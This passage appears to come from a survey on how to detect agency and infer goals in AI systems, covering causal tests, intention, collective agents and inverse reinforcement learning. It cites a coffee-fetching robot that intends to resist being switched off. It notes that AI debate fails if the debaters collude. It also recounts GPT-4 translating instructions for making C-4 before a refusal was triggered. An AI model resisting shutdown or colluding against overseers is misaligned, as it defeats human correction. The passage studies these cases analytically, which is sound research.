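Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on the earlier analysis of recommenders, commented on the online summary by Kenton and colleagues. He agreed that the definition works once the variables have been neatly divided into object-level variables and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with that division, so someone has to decide what counts as its policy and which of the policy's causes count as representing the effects of its actions. (They can only be representations, because an action can't cause itself.) Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that these questions have right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

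Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division but replied that repetition provides a natural one. In this division, the mechanisms are whatever carries over from round to round. The paper's appendix works through the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. Its rule in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. Omitting the first round's events from the graph leaves an arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's decision rule. The appendix then merges the two rounds' mechanisms, so that setting a merged mechanism sets it in both rounds.

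This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to choose the object-level variables and decide where one round ends and the next begins, and some important decisions happen only once. Everitt said that reflexes and ants would be different if evolution had taken place in a different world, so they reflect a decision by evolution. This attributes the agency to evolution rather than to the ant. He also suggested that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies how concepts such as influence and incentive relate, whether or not anyone can run the algorithms.

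*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on this one and adds the explicit condition that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. This condition makes Carey's question about representations part of the definition but doesn't answer it.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate how the labels depend on which variables the model includes. When it includes the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether the reading is correct, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is a utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the reading makes it the utility. These labels are compatible because they are partial descriptions of somebody making a thermometer to get correct readings. But an assessor who took "decision" to mean that the thermometer itself was an agent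 would be wrong.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that dependence on a frame makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and proposes classifying systems by how they process information instead. But as with the two-room robot, others can still check a verdict that is relative to stated variables if they know how to measure and set each one. Kenton and colleagues advise making clear how to do both for every variable, including mechanisms, which rules out a "policy" that exists only in the modeller's diagram.

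### Fixing an outcome to find the reason for an action

The causal definition identifies what a system values for its own sake. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar experiment to find out which outcomes a system intends, including those it wants only as a means to something else. The experiment is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system still has a reason to act as it did. For example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

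This test separates intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knows the car will burn.

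Someone may also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, but keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing one benefit at a time could give misleading results, so the definition allows the experimenter to guarantee several outcomes together. It counts only the smallest sets of outcomes that, when guaranteed, remove the reason for the action, so it excludes the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

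The same rule applies to the circumstances in which an outcome occurs. The mouse on ice, going right, gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, which has probability 0.675, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left, which has probability 0.025. Guaranteeing the cheese in the first case would raise the success rate of going left from 0.30 to 0.975. That is above the 0.70 it gets by going right, so its reason for going right would disappear. Guaranteeing it only in the second case would raise the rate to just 0.325. The mouse therefore intends to get the cheese by keeping its footing, but doesn't intend the lucky slips. (This depends on how finely one divides the circumstances. If some irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, splits them into many small cases, some of the smallest sufficient sets do include lucky slips.)

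The mouse also intends to be on the right-hand square, because if it were sure to end up there anyway, it would have no reason to choose right. Under the test for terminal arrows, that square is only a means to the cheese. An assessor worried about what a system will do on the way to its goal may care about the means as well as the goal. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot that fetches coffee intends to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

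These calculations require the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world. An observer who knows neither can use Ward and colleagues' behavioural version, in which an outcome is intended if guaranteeing it changes the policy, again using the smallest sets. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally after every intervention and chooses its original policy over the alternative only when the original brings strictly more utility. Without the second condition, Alice might keep watering her plants out of habit. On its own, the behavioural version applies to almost anything that responds to interventions, so it is only as convincing as the case for treating the system as a rational agent.

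Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition of intention with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained one agent on such levels and another on levels with coins in various places. The first agent still runs to the end when the coin is directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. In the same situation, the second agent no longer heads for the end, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that checking every set of outcomes, as the definition requires, is infeasible.

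They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing the prompt to say that the outcome it might be aiming for was already guaranteed. When told to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but not when the user had mentioned an apple. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. These are single exchanges, and the researchers had to judge when a different answer amounted to a different policy.

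Another exchange shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Guaranteeing the outcome changed the behaviour, so by the definition GPT-4 had intended the user to know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case it never had that intention. Alternatively, it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

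On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Researchers could check this by naming C-4 in the request without claiming that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming the explosive would be enough to explain both refusals, and neither would show what the original translation was for.

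## When the agent is the training process or the group

The mouse that adapted to the ice did so by learning between runs. If the mouse were a neural network, an experimenter could switch off its learning after a few hundred runs and then test it. The network would keep going to the right even after the ice had reversed, so it would fail the causal test that the learning mouse passed. Anyone who reports a positive result therefore has to say whether the system includes the process that produced its behaviour.

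### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues apply this distinction to a thermostat. Like Levine's thermostat, theirs won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. In reinforcement learning, training in a different environment would generally produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent too. The finished policy generally isn't one, because its weights are frozen and it can't adjust to a change in what its actions do.

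A verdict on the training process predicts what the system would do after retraining, while a verdict on the frozen policy predicts what the existing system will do if the world changes without retraining. A deployed recommender includes the training process if its owner retrains it every night on new clicks, but not if it never changes after release. Goal pursuit is emergent here in the sense that a fixed learning rule and a frozen policy adapt together, though neither adapts alone. An experimenter can show this by changing what the actions cause, then retraining one copy of the policy and leaving another unchanged.

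Kenton and colleagues say that frozen policies are *generally* not agents, and policies with a memory show why the word "generally" is needed. For example, a network with fixed weights might repeat its last move on the ice if that move brought cheese, and otherwise switch direction. In the original setting, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.70, and the network then goes right again. A move to the left fails with probability 0.70, and the network then switches to the right. It therefore goes right on 70% of runs.

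| System | Original ice | Reversed ice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | always right, succeeds 0.70 | always right, succeeds 0.30 |
| Retrained after the change | always right, succeeds 0.70 | always left, succeeds 0.70 |
| Frozen, remembers the last run | right 70% of the time, succeeds 0.58 | left 70% of the time, succeeds 0.58 |

The network with a memory adapts although none of its weights change, and it stops adapting when adapting would be useless. If the mouse always slides to the same square whichever side the network chooses, the network chooses left and right equally often in the long run, wherever the cheese usually is. It therefore passes the test for pursuing cheese when judged by how often it chooses each side.

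Whether the network counts as an agent depends on what counts as a round. Everitt suggests that the mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next. If a round is a single run, the memory carries over, and the rule for the next run changes when the ice does. If a round is instead a hundred runs, after which the experimenter wipes the memory, the policy is the whole mapping from remembered runs to the next move, and that mapping never changes. So the network is an agent if a round is one run, but not if it is a hundred. The same problem arises with GPT-4 in Ward and colleagues' experiments, where its answers changed with the prompt while its weights stayed the same. An assessor who wants to know whether a deployed system can adapt should test it over the longest stretch for which it keeps its memory, whether or not it then counts as an agent.

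### Systems that move towards a target

Once the system includes its designers, it isn't obvious what else to include. The AI researcher Alex Flint avoids the problem by treating everything involved as a single system. He defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, called its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

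Suppose a team of builders is in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a plan for a house. If someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day, so the contents of the chamber are an optimising system. A ball in a valley is also one, but it recovers from far fewer disturbances. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, whereas a robot moving the ball to the bottom would lift the ball over the barrier. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because a small push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return.

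On this account, the tendency belongs to the whole system rather than its parts, since no single brick moves towards becoming a house. An observer can test for the tendency by disturbing the system in many places and seeing whether it still reaches the same target. Unless the observer has some reason to exclude it, even a metal bar whose temperature evens out passes this test, because it moves from many starting points to a small set of end points. *Defining optimization* notes that no formal definition of an optimising system is yet generally accepted.

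Kenton and colleagues call the proposal insightful but complain that it doesn't say which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint does consider whether a small change could redirect the system to another target, as an edit to a robot's memory could. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes. In the sealed chamber, a new plan would produce a different house, but so would swapping the bricks for timber.

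Flint deliberately left open which part of a system does the optimising, because some optimising systems have no such part. A tree grows towards its mature form, but nobody can point to the part of it that does this. Still, the omission matters to anyone who needs to know which component to retrain or switch off.

### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose counting several agents as one if a simpler model, with a single rational agent in their place, correctly predicts what happens under interventions.

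The first example is the actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², so neither part is trying to maximise the reward, although the two together seem to be.

Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 0 does so with probability 0.2. Reward follows with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic rates action 1 at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and action 0 at 0.26, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the ratings swap as well and the actor takes action 0. If the experimenter swaps the rewards but holds the critic's ratings fixed, the actor keeps taking action 1, because changes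 in the world affect its choice only through the critic's ratings.

This matters for safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned such analysis because of a reasonable-looking graph in which only the critic is an agent. Reading incentives off that graph would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. They suggested a coarser graph with one agent that acts for the sake of the reward, but didn't say what made it legitimate.

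Jørgensen and colleagues supply the justification. They start with a detailed model and a simpler one, each with object-level variables and mechanisms, and set three conditions:

- each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and no two stand for the same one;
- a function τ translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, and a function ω translates interventions on their mechanisms;
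- for every intervention y that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes, the two models agree:

distribution of τ(detailed variables) after y = distribution of simple variables after ω(y).

The simple model is a *strong* abstraction if, in addition, every possible setting of each of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

A mechanism in the simple model is an agent with utility U if it follows one of the policies that a given standard of rationality allows for U, whatever the other mechanisms are. The usual standard is best response, which means maximising expected utility while everyone else's policy stays fixed. Any mechanism counts as an agent if U is constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same observations in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

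In the actor-critic case, the simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward and drops the critic. The actor chooses action 1 when the critic rates it at least as high as action 0. If the ratings are accurate, this rule also maximises expected reward, so the simple model is a strong abstraction whose single agent pursues the reward. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions, although the critic's utility penalises errors only about the action the actor takes. If the critic wrongly rated action 0 at 0.1 after the swap, the actor would keep choosing action 1, worth 0.26, over action 0, worth 0.74, and the critic would never be penalised for the error.

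The pair has a goal that neither part has alone. The evidence is that the pair's choice follows the reward after both parts have had time to adjust, but not while the experimenter holds the critic fixed.

### Shared goals and fixed parts

The criterion gives a different answer from Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 2, which merges agents that share a utility function. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents might also both choose 1, but they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. The single-agent model doesn't predict that outcome, so the pair isn't a collective agent under best response.

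The conclusion changes if each agent chooses as though the other will adjust to it, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Both agents then choose 1. If the two matching choices were equally good, the agents might pick different ones, each expecting the other to follow, so they would also need a common way of breaking ties. Sharing a goal is therefore not enough to make a group one agent. To look for the difference, an observer can check whether the group ever settles on an outcome that all its members would prefer to leave together.

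Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules out emergence in some cases. If the simple model is a strong abstraction, each part of the supposed agent keeps the same rule in every setting, and τ doesn't merge different values of what the agent observes, then the supposed agent is at most a trivial one. The condition on merging is needed because a fixed rule can otherwise seem to change. If τ merged 5° and 15° into "cold", a heater that runs hard at 5° and gently at 15° would seem to change its response to cold days whenever very cold days became more common.

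They suggest that results of this kind could help provide assurance about AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their claims. Debate fails if the systems collude. The assurance is limited, however, if the debaters have frozen weights but can remember what has been said. When a whole debate counts as one round, their rules are fixed and the theorem may apply, but they could still adapt to each other from turn to turn. The models also describe equilibria, so they leave out learning that cycles without settling.

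### Countries as agents

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. Interventions such as taxes or advocacy lower a for individual citizens. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility is Aq − Bq² − DQ², and the agent's best choice is

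q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

For two of the three voting rules, the researchers estimated D/B from how a country reacted when only other countries' citizens had changed their preferences. For the random dictator rule, they used an average over the citizens. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to estimate A/B for each country from the citizens' new preferences. The table shows the error summed over the countries and averaged over 500 further interventions. The baseline assumes that interventions have no effect.

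| Voting rule | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total utility, with payments that encourage honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Follow the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first rule, each country is certain to act as one agent, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility. The small remaining error comes from estimation.

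The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. The network receives every citizen's preferences and can give each country any value of A/B. Setting A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q exactly reproduces whatever pollution levels a deterministic vote produces. This is the old problem that any behaviour fits some utility function. A low error shows that the network has learned what the vote produces, which it could do even if the countries pursued no goals. The random dictator rule probably scores badly in large part because the network has no information about who will be drawn. A harder test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens and check whether that value still predicted how the country reacts to other countries.

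### Rules that change themselves

Drawing boundaries is especially hard when one information-processing system operates inside another, as in every organism. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* therefore classifies systems by how they turn an input I into a response R. Ignoring noise, its three classes are as follows.

| Class | Rule | Simulated example | Response plotted against input |
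|---|---|---|---|
| I: no memory | R = αI, where α doesn't depend on I | thermostatic switch | two fixed lines |
| II: memory, fixed rule | R = T[I], where T is fixed | memristor | a loop that retraces itself |
| III: rule changes | R = T[I], where each R alters the next T | adaptive memristor | a loop that drifts |

A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. The adaptive version also adjusts its sensitivity and offset according to slow averages of its own activity. In a further simulation, the input reversed abruptly at regular intervals. The switch responded at once, the plain memristor lagged by a constant amount, and the adaptive one fell further and further out of step with the input. Under the proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, but not every Class III system is an agent.

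The classes are less objective than these measurements suggest. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity and offset follow fixed equations, so if one counts them as part of its internal state, its rule never changes and it belongs in Class II. The paper puts recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, in Class III. Yet with frozen weights, only that state changes, as in the plain memristor. On/off thermostats appear as examples of both Class I and Class II. As with the network that remembered its last run, the observer has to decide what is state and what is rule. The classification therefore still depends on a frame, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

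A system takes the highest class of anything it contains. A house with one adaptive memristor is therefore in Class III, and so is its street, so the class doesn't show which of the nested systems is the agent. Emergence would mean that the whole changes its rule in response to its own outputs when none of its parts does so alone. A lasting drift in the response to a repeated input would be evidence of that, but not of a goal. For example, a kitchen knife also fits the Class III equation, because each cut blunts it slightly and changes the next one.

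## Working out which goal it is and what it predicts in new situations

An assessor can have good evidence that a system pursues some goal and still identify the wrong one. In the cliff experiments with MEG, for instance, a search found a reward that predicted the policy better than the reward for which the policy was optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard method for inferring which goal a system has, assumes that the system has one, so it would return a reward function even for the rock that blocks a pipe.

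Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. In its simplest form, the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, sees the whole policy, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The problem is to work out the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem about which reward functions qualify. A policy π is optimal for rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

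(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a and P_π give the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the policy. In words, the system must never gain by leaving its policy for one step and then returning to it.

### Three squares and too many goals

Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three squares, A, B and C. At each step it tries to move left or right, and it stays put if a wall blocks it. This mouse always goes right, so it ends up in C and remains there. Let a, b and c be the rewards for a step that ends in A, B and C respectively, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

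If the mouse stepped left from C and came straight back, it would collect b once in place of c, so b can't exceed c. If it bumped into the wall in A before setting off, it would collect a, b, c, c, … instead of b, c, c, c, …, and this must not pay either. The theorem therefore comes down to two conditions:

b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c.

(The condition for stepping left from B follows from these.) Many rewards satisfy both.

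| Reward in A, B, C | What the mouse would want |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | only C |
| 5, 5, 7 | only C, in different units |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | C most, but B nearly as much |
| 0.8, 0, 1 | C most, but A nearly as much |
| 0, 0, 0 | nothing in particular |

Doubling the rewards in the top row and adding 5 gives the row below it. This ambiguity is harmless because no behaviour could ever distinguish the two. The difference between the rewards that value A highly and those that value B highly matters more, because if someone walls off C, the mouse will settle in whichever of A and B it prefers.

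The choice widens again if rewards can depend on the move and not just on the square where it ends. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, a form of reward shaping. The table applies it to the mouse that wants only C, with a potential of 10 in B and 0 elsewhere.

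| Move | Old reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| B to C | 1 | −9 |
| C to B | 0 | 9 |
| C to C | 1 | 1 |

Always going right is still optimal, even though the last column makes it look as if the mouse loves arriving in B and hates leaving it. From C, a trip to B and back brings 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, while two steps spent in C bring 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Both totals are the same as before shaping. Over a long run the potentials cancel, except for that of the starting square. Shaping therefore lowers the total of every policy by 10 if the mouse starts in B and by nothing if it starts elsewhere, so it never changes which policy is better.

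Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how far this kind of ambiguity extends. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, if and only if you can turn one into the other by shaping it, multiplying it by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. For example, if a move on ice succeeds 75% of the time, adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 3 from the reward for slipping leaves the average unchanged.

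### Choosing the environment

Walling off C would show whether the mouse prefers A or B. Amin and Singh work out how much an observer can learn from such experiments. They call an ambiguity *experimental* if the same agent would behave differently in some other environment, and experiments can remove this kind. An ambiguity is *representational* if it concerns only the units or the possibility of a constant reward.

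In the most favourable case, the observer can decide what every action does in every state. The procedure is then:

1. Divide the states into pairs. In each pair, let one action stay put and the other switch to the partner state, and see where the agent goes. The preferred states advance to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
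2. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability x and otherwise to the worst.
3. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least x on a scale from 0 to 1. Raise x if it stays, lower it if it gambles, and repeat.

Suppose B is worth 0.8 to the mouse. The mouse stays in B when x is 0.5 or 0.75 but gambles when x is 0.875, so after three trials the observer knows that the value of B is between 0.75 and 0.875. Each trial halves the interval, and after seven it is less than 0.01 wide. Since the observer can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a permitted error of ε.

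The result holds only under the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, its rewards attach to states and stay the same throughout, and the observer sees its full policy. Even then, however many experiments the observer runs, the agent's behaviour still fits a constant reward, which would make it indifferent between outcomes. Amin and Singh's definition of success therefore covers only agents whose reward is not constant. To rule out indifference, an observer has to ask how likely an indifferent mouse would be to make such consistent choices, which is a comparison with chance like the one used in MEG.

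Most experimenters can do little more than change the layout of a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x and passes another square, y, on the way. It may also value y. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, the observer learns more by building a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and seeing the agent settle at y. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, y must then be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times as much as x.

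For such cases they propose always building the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. They tested this on simulated 10-by-10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method restricted to a single maze was off by more than 5 on average for the square it misjudged most.

### A wrong model of the agent

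Real systems are rarely optimal, so IRL needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward. Skalse and Abate study what happens when this model is wrong. They assume the observer has unlimited data and count the inferred reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. In the table, "Boltzmann" is Baker and colleagues' rule, with its rationality parameter β.

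| Model the observer assumes | Gets the optimal policies right | Gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | only if the model is exactly right and the agent uses every optimal action | never |
| Boltzmann | if the agent takes each action sometimes and the best actions most often | if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | under a condition with no simple description | if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong |

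The result in the middle row is encouraging if you only want to know what the agent is aiming at. Suppose an agent makes random mistakes one time in ten, spread equally over the wrong actions. A Boltzmann observer will correctly identify its best actions. But the agent falls from a cliff as often as it takes a harmless detour, so the observer will also conclude that the agent dislikes both equally.

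None of these models is robust to an error about the discount factor or about what actions do. In the mouse's corridor, for example, going right is best under both the original reward and the shaped one when γ = 0.9, so an observer who assumes 0.9 has no reason to prefer one reward to the other. If the mouse's real discount factor is 0.5, it should still stay in C under the original reward, but under the shaped one, staying in C is worth 2 and shuttling between C and B is worth 6. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't establish afterwards which one an agent used.

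Even an observer with the right model can't be sure that the inferred reward will predict behaviour when the effects of actions change. On ice where a move succeeds 75% of the time, adding 1 to the reward for keeping one's footing and subtracting 3 for slipping leaves the average reward unchanged. If the success rate falls to 25%, the same adjustment lowers the average reward by 2 per step. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by attaching rewards only to states and watching the agent in many environments.

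These theorems are less discouraging than they sound, because they require exact agreement. A slightly wrong discount factor presumably gives a nearly correct reward, though Skalse and Abate left that for later work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also report that Chan and colleagues tested many models of people from behavioural psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Narrowing the set of candidate goals can help too. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

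### Rational, anti-rational or goal-free

An observer who has no model of the agent must infer how it plans as well as what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a *planner* as whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

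For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, namely the one that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Knowing the whole policy therefore doesn't rule out a single reward function. The mouse that always goes right has at least these three explanations:

| Reading | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 in C, 0 elsewhere | chooses the best policy for the reward |
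| Anti-rational | −1 in C, 0 elsewhere | chooses the worst policy for the reward |
| Goal-free | 0 everywhere | follows this policy, whatever the reward |

Choosing the environment doesn't help here, because in any maze where a rational mouse heads for C, a mouse that hates C and plans perversely heads there too. A goal-free mouse can do the same if its rule covers all the mazes.

Most people would say that the rational reading is simply the most economical. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that economy doesn't favour it, measuring the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it:

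1. Running a planner on a reward function yields the policy. With a few extra instructions, then, a program for any explanation becomes a program for the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the program for the policy into a goal-free explanation. They can also turn it into a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
3. These trivial explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is.
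4. Two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, turn any explanation into its opposite. Wanting C and hating C are thus about equally complex.

How much this matters depends on what "slightly" means. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But an instruction to choose the worst option is normally as short as one to choose the best, so it isn't obvious that the anti-rational reading needs extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a programming language specifically to make the sensible explanation the shortest. They exclude such languages by requiring that the language can express operations like the double minus sign briefly.

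The effect that limited the odds for "agent" under the Solomonoff prior, where a device could contain a planner, also favours the goal-free reading. Allowing for running time doesn't remove this advantage, since a program that doesn't use the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could then mix the trivial explanations, using one in some states and another in the rest.

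They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wishes would have to say how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also settle questions people disagree about, such as which choices in a well-known set of gambles are rational. The policy doesn't contain these answers, so including them makes the account longer. This argument is weaker for a chess program, whose goal and planner may both be short. Even there, simplicity would allow the sensible explanation but not single it out.

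### Adding assumptions

People often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. One is that agents tend to do better than chance at getting what they want, which is enough to exclude the anti-rational mouse. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is a stronger assumption of the same kind.

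Researchers can also try to learn the planner from examples. Shah and colleagues did this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that they met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising one such attempt, which starts from a planner that makes only random mistakes and adapts it to an agent whose mistakes are systematic.

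Knowing the system's structure also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds a pair of tens, and that is unlikely. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, in which case she expects to win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and be judging by his confidence, in which case she expects to lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to match the bet.

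If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code this way assumes that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and interpreting signals in a brain requires a similar assumption. An observer could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume so much about people.

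A trained system's history can supply some of the missing assumptions. Training that rewards a network for reaching C favours networks that reach C. A network that reached C while aiming to avoid it would need a planner that reliably chose actions contrary to that aim, and training seems unlikely to produce this combination. Training is much more likely to produce a habit of going right, so the network's history does little to rule out the explanation that it has no goal.

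### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much such an observer can predict. Their system makes a decision d that maximises the expected value of a utility Y, between 0 and 1, according to its internal model of the world. They assume that the system has such a model, though other theorems suggest that a sufficiently general agent must have one.

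The observer sees the utility and knows how often each outcome follows each decision in the training environment. The system is *grounded* there, meaning its model gives the same frequencies. Then somebody fixes a variable Z at a value z. The system knows about this change but has no experience of its results. Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

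Their main theorem gives an exact condition for weak predictability. If Y is either 0 or 1 and the system has no other information about the case, the condition becomes fairly simple. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P(Y = 1 and Z = z, given d) − P(Y = 1 and Z = z, given d*) − P(Z ≠ z, given d*) > 0.

The first two terms compare the decisions in cases where Z already had the value z, so fixing Z at z changes nothing. The last term is the share of cases where Z had another value. Nobody has seen what happens in those cases when Z changes to z, so the system might believe that d would always fail in them and d* would always succeed.

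In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Each patient belongs to one of five equally common types, but neither the observer nor the AI can see which.

| Type | Blood pressure (Z) | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

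Treatment 1 works for three in five patient types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which fixes Z at 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, where treatment 1 cures 0.4 of all patients and treatment 0 cures 0.2. The remaining types make up 0.6 of all patients. If the AI believes that, with the added drug, treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none, it puts treatment 1 behind by 0.4 overall. If it believes the opposite, it puts treatment 1 ahead by 0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice.

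With different numbers, the same calculation does give a prediction. Suppose that nine patients in ten already had Z = 1, and that treatment 1 worked for seven of those nine and treatment 0 for two. In the worst case, treatment 1's success rate would still be higher than treatment 0's by 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4, so an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

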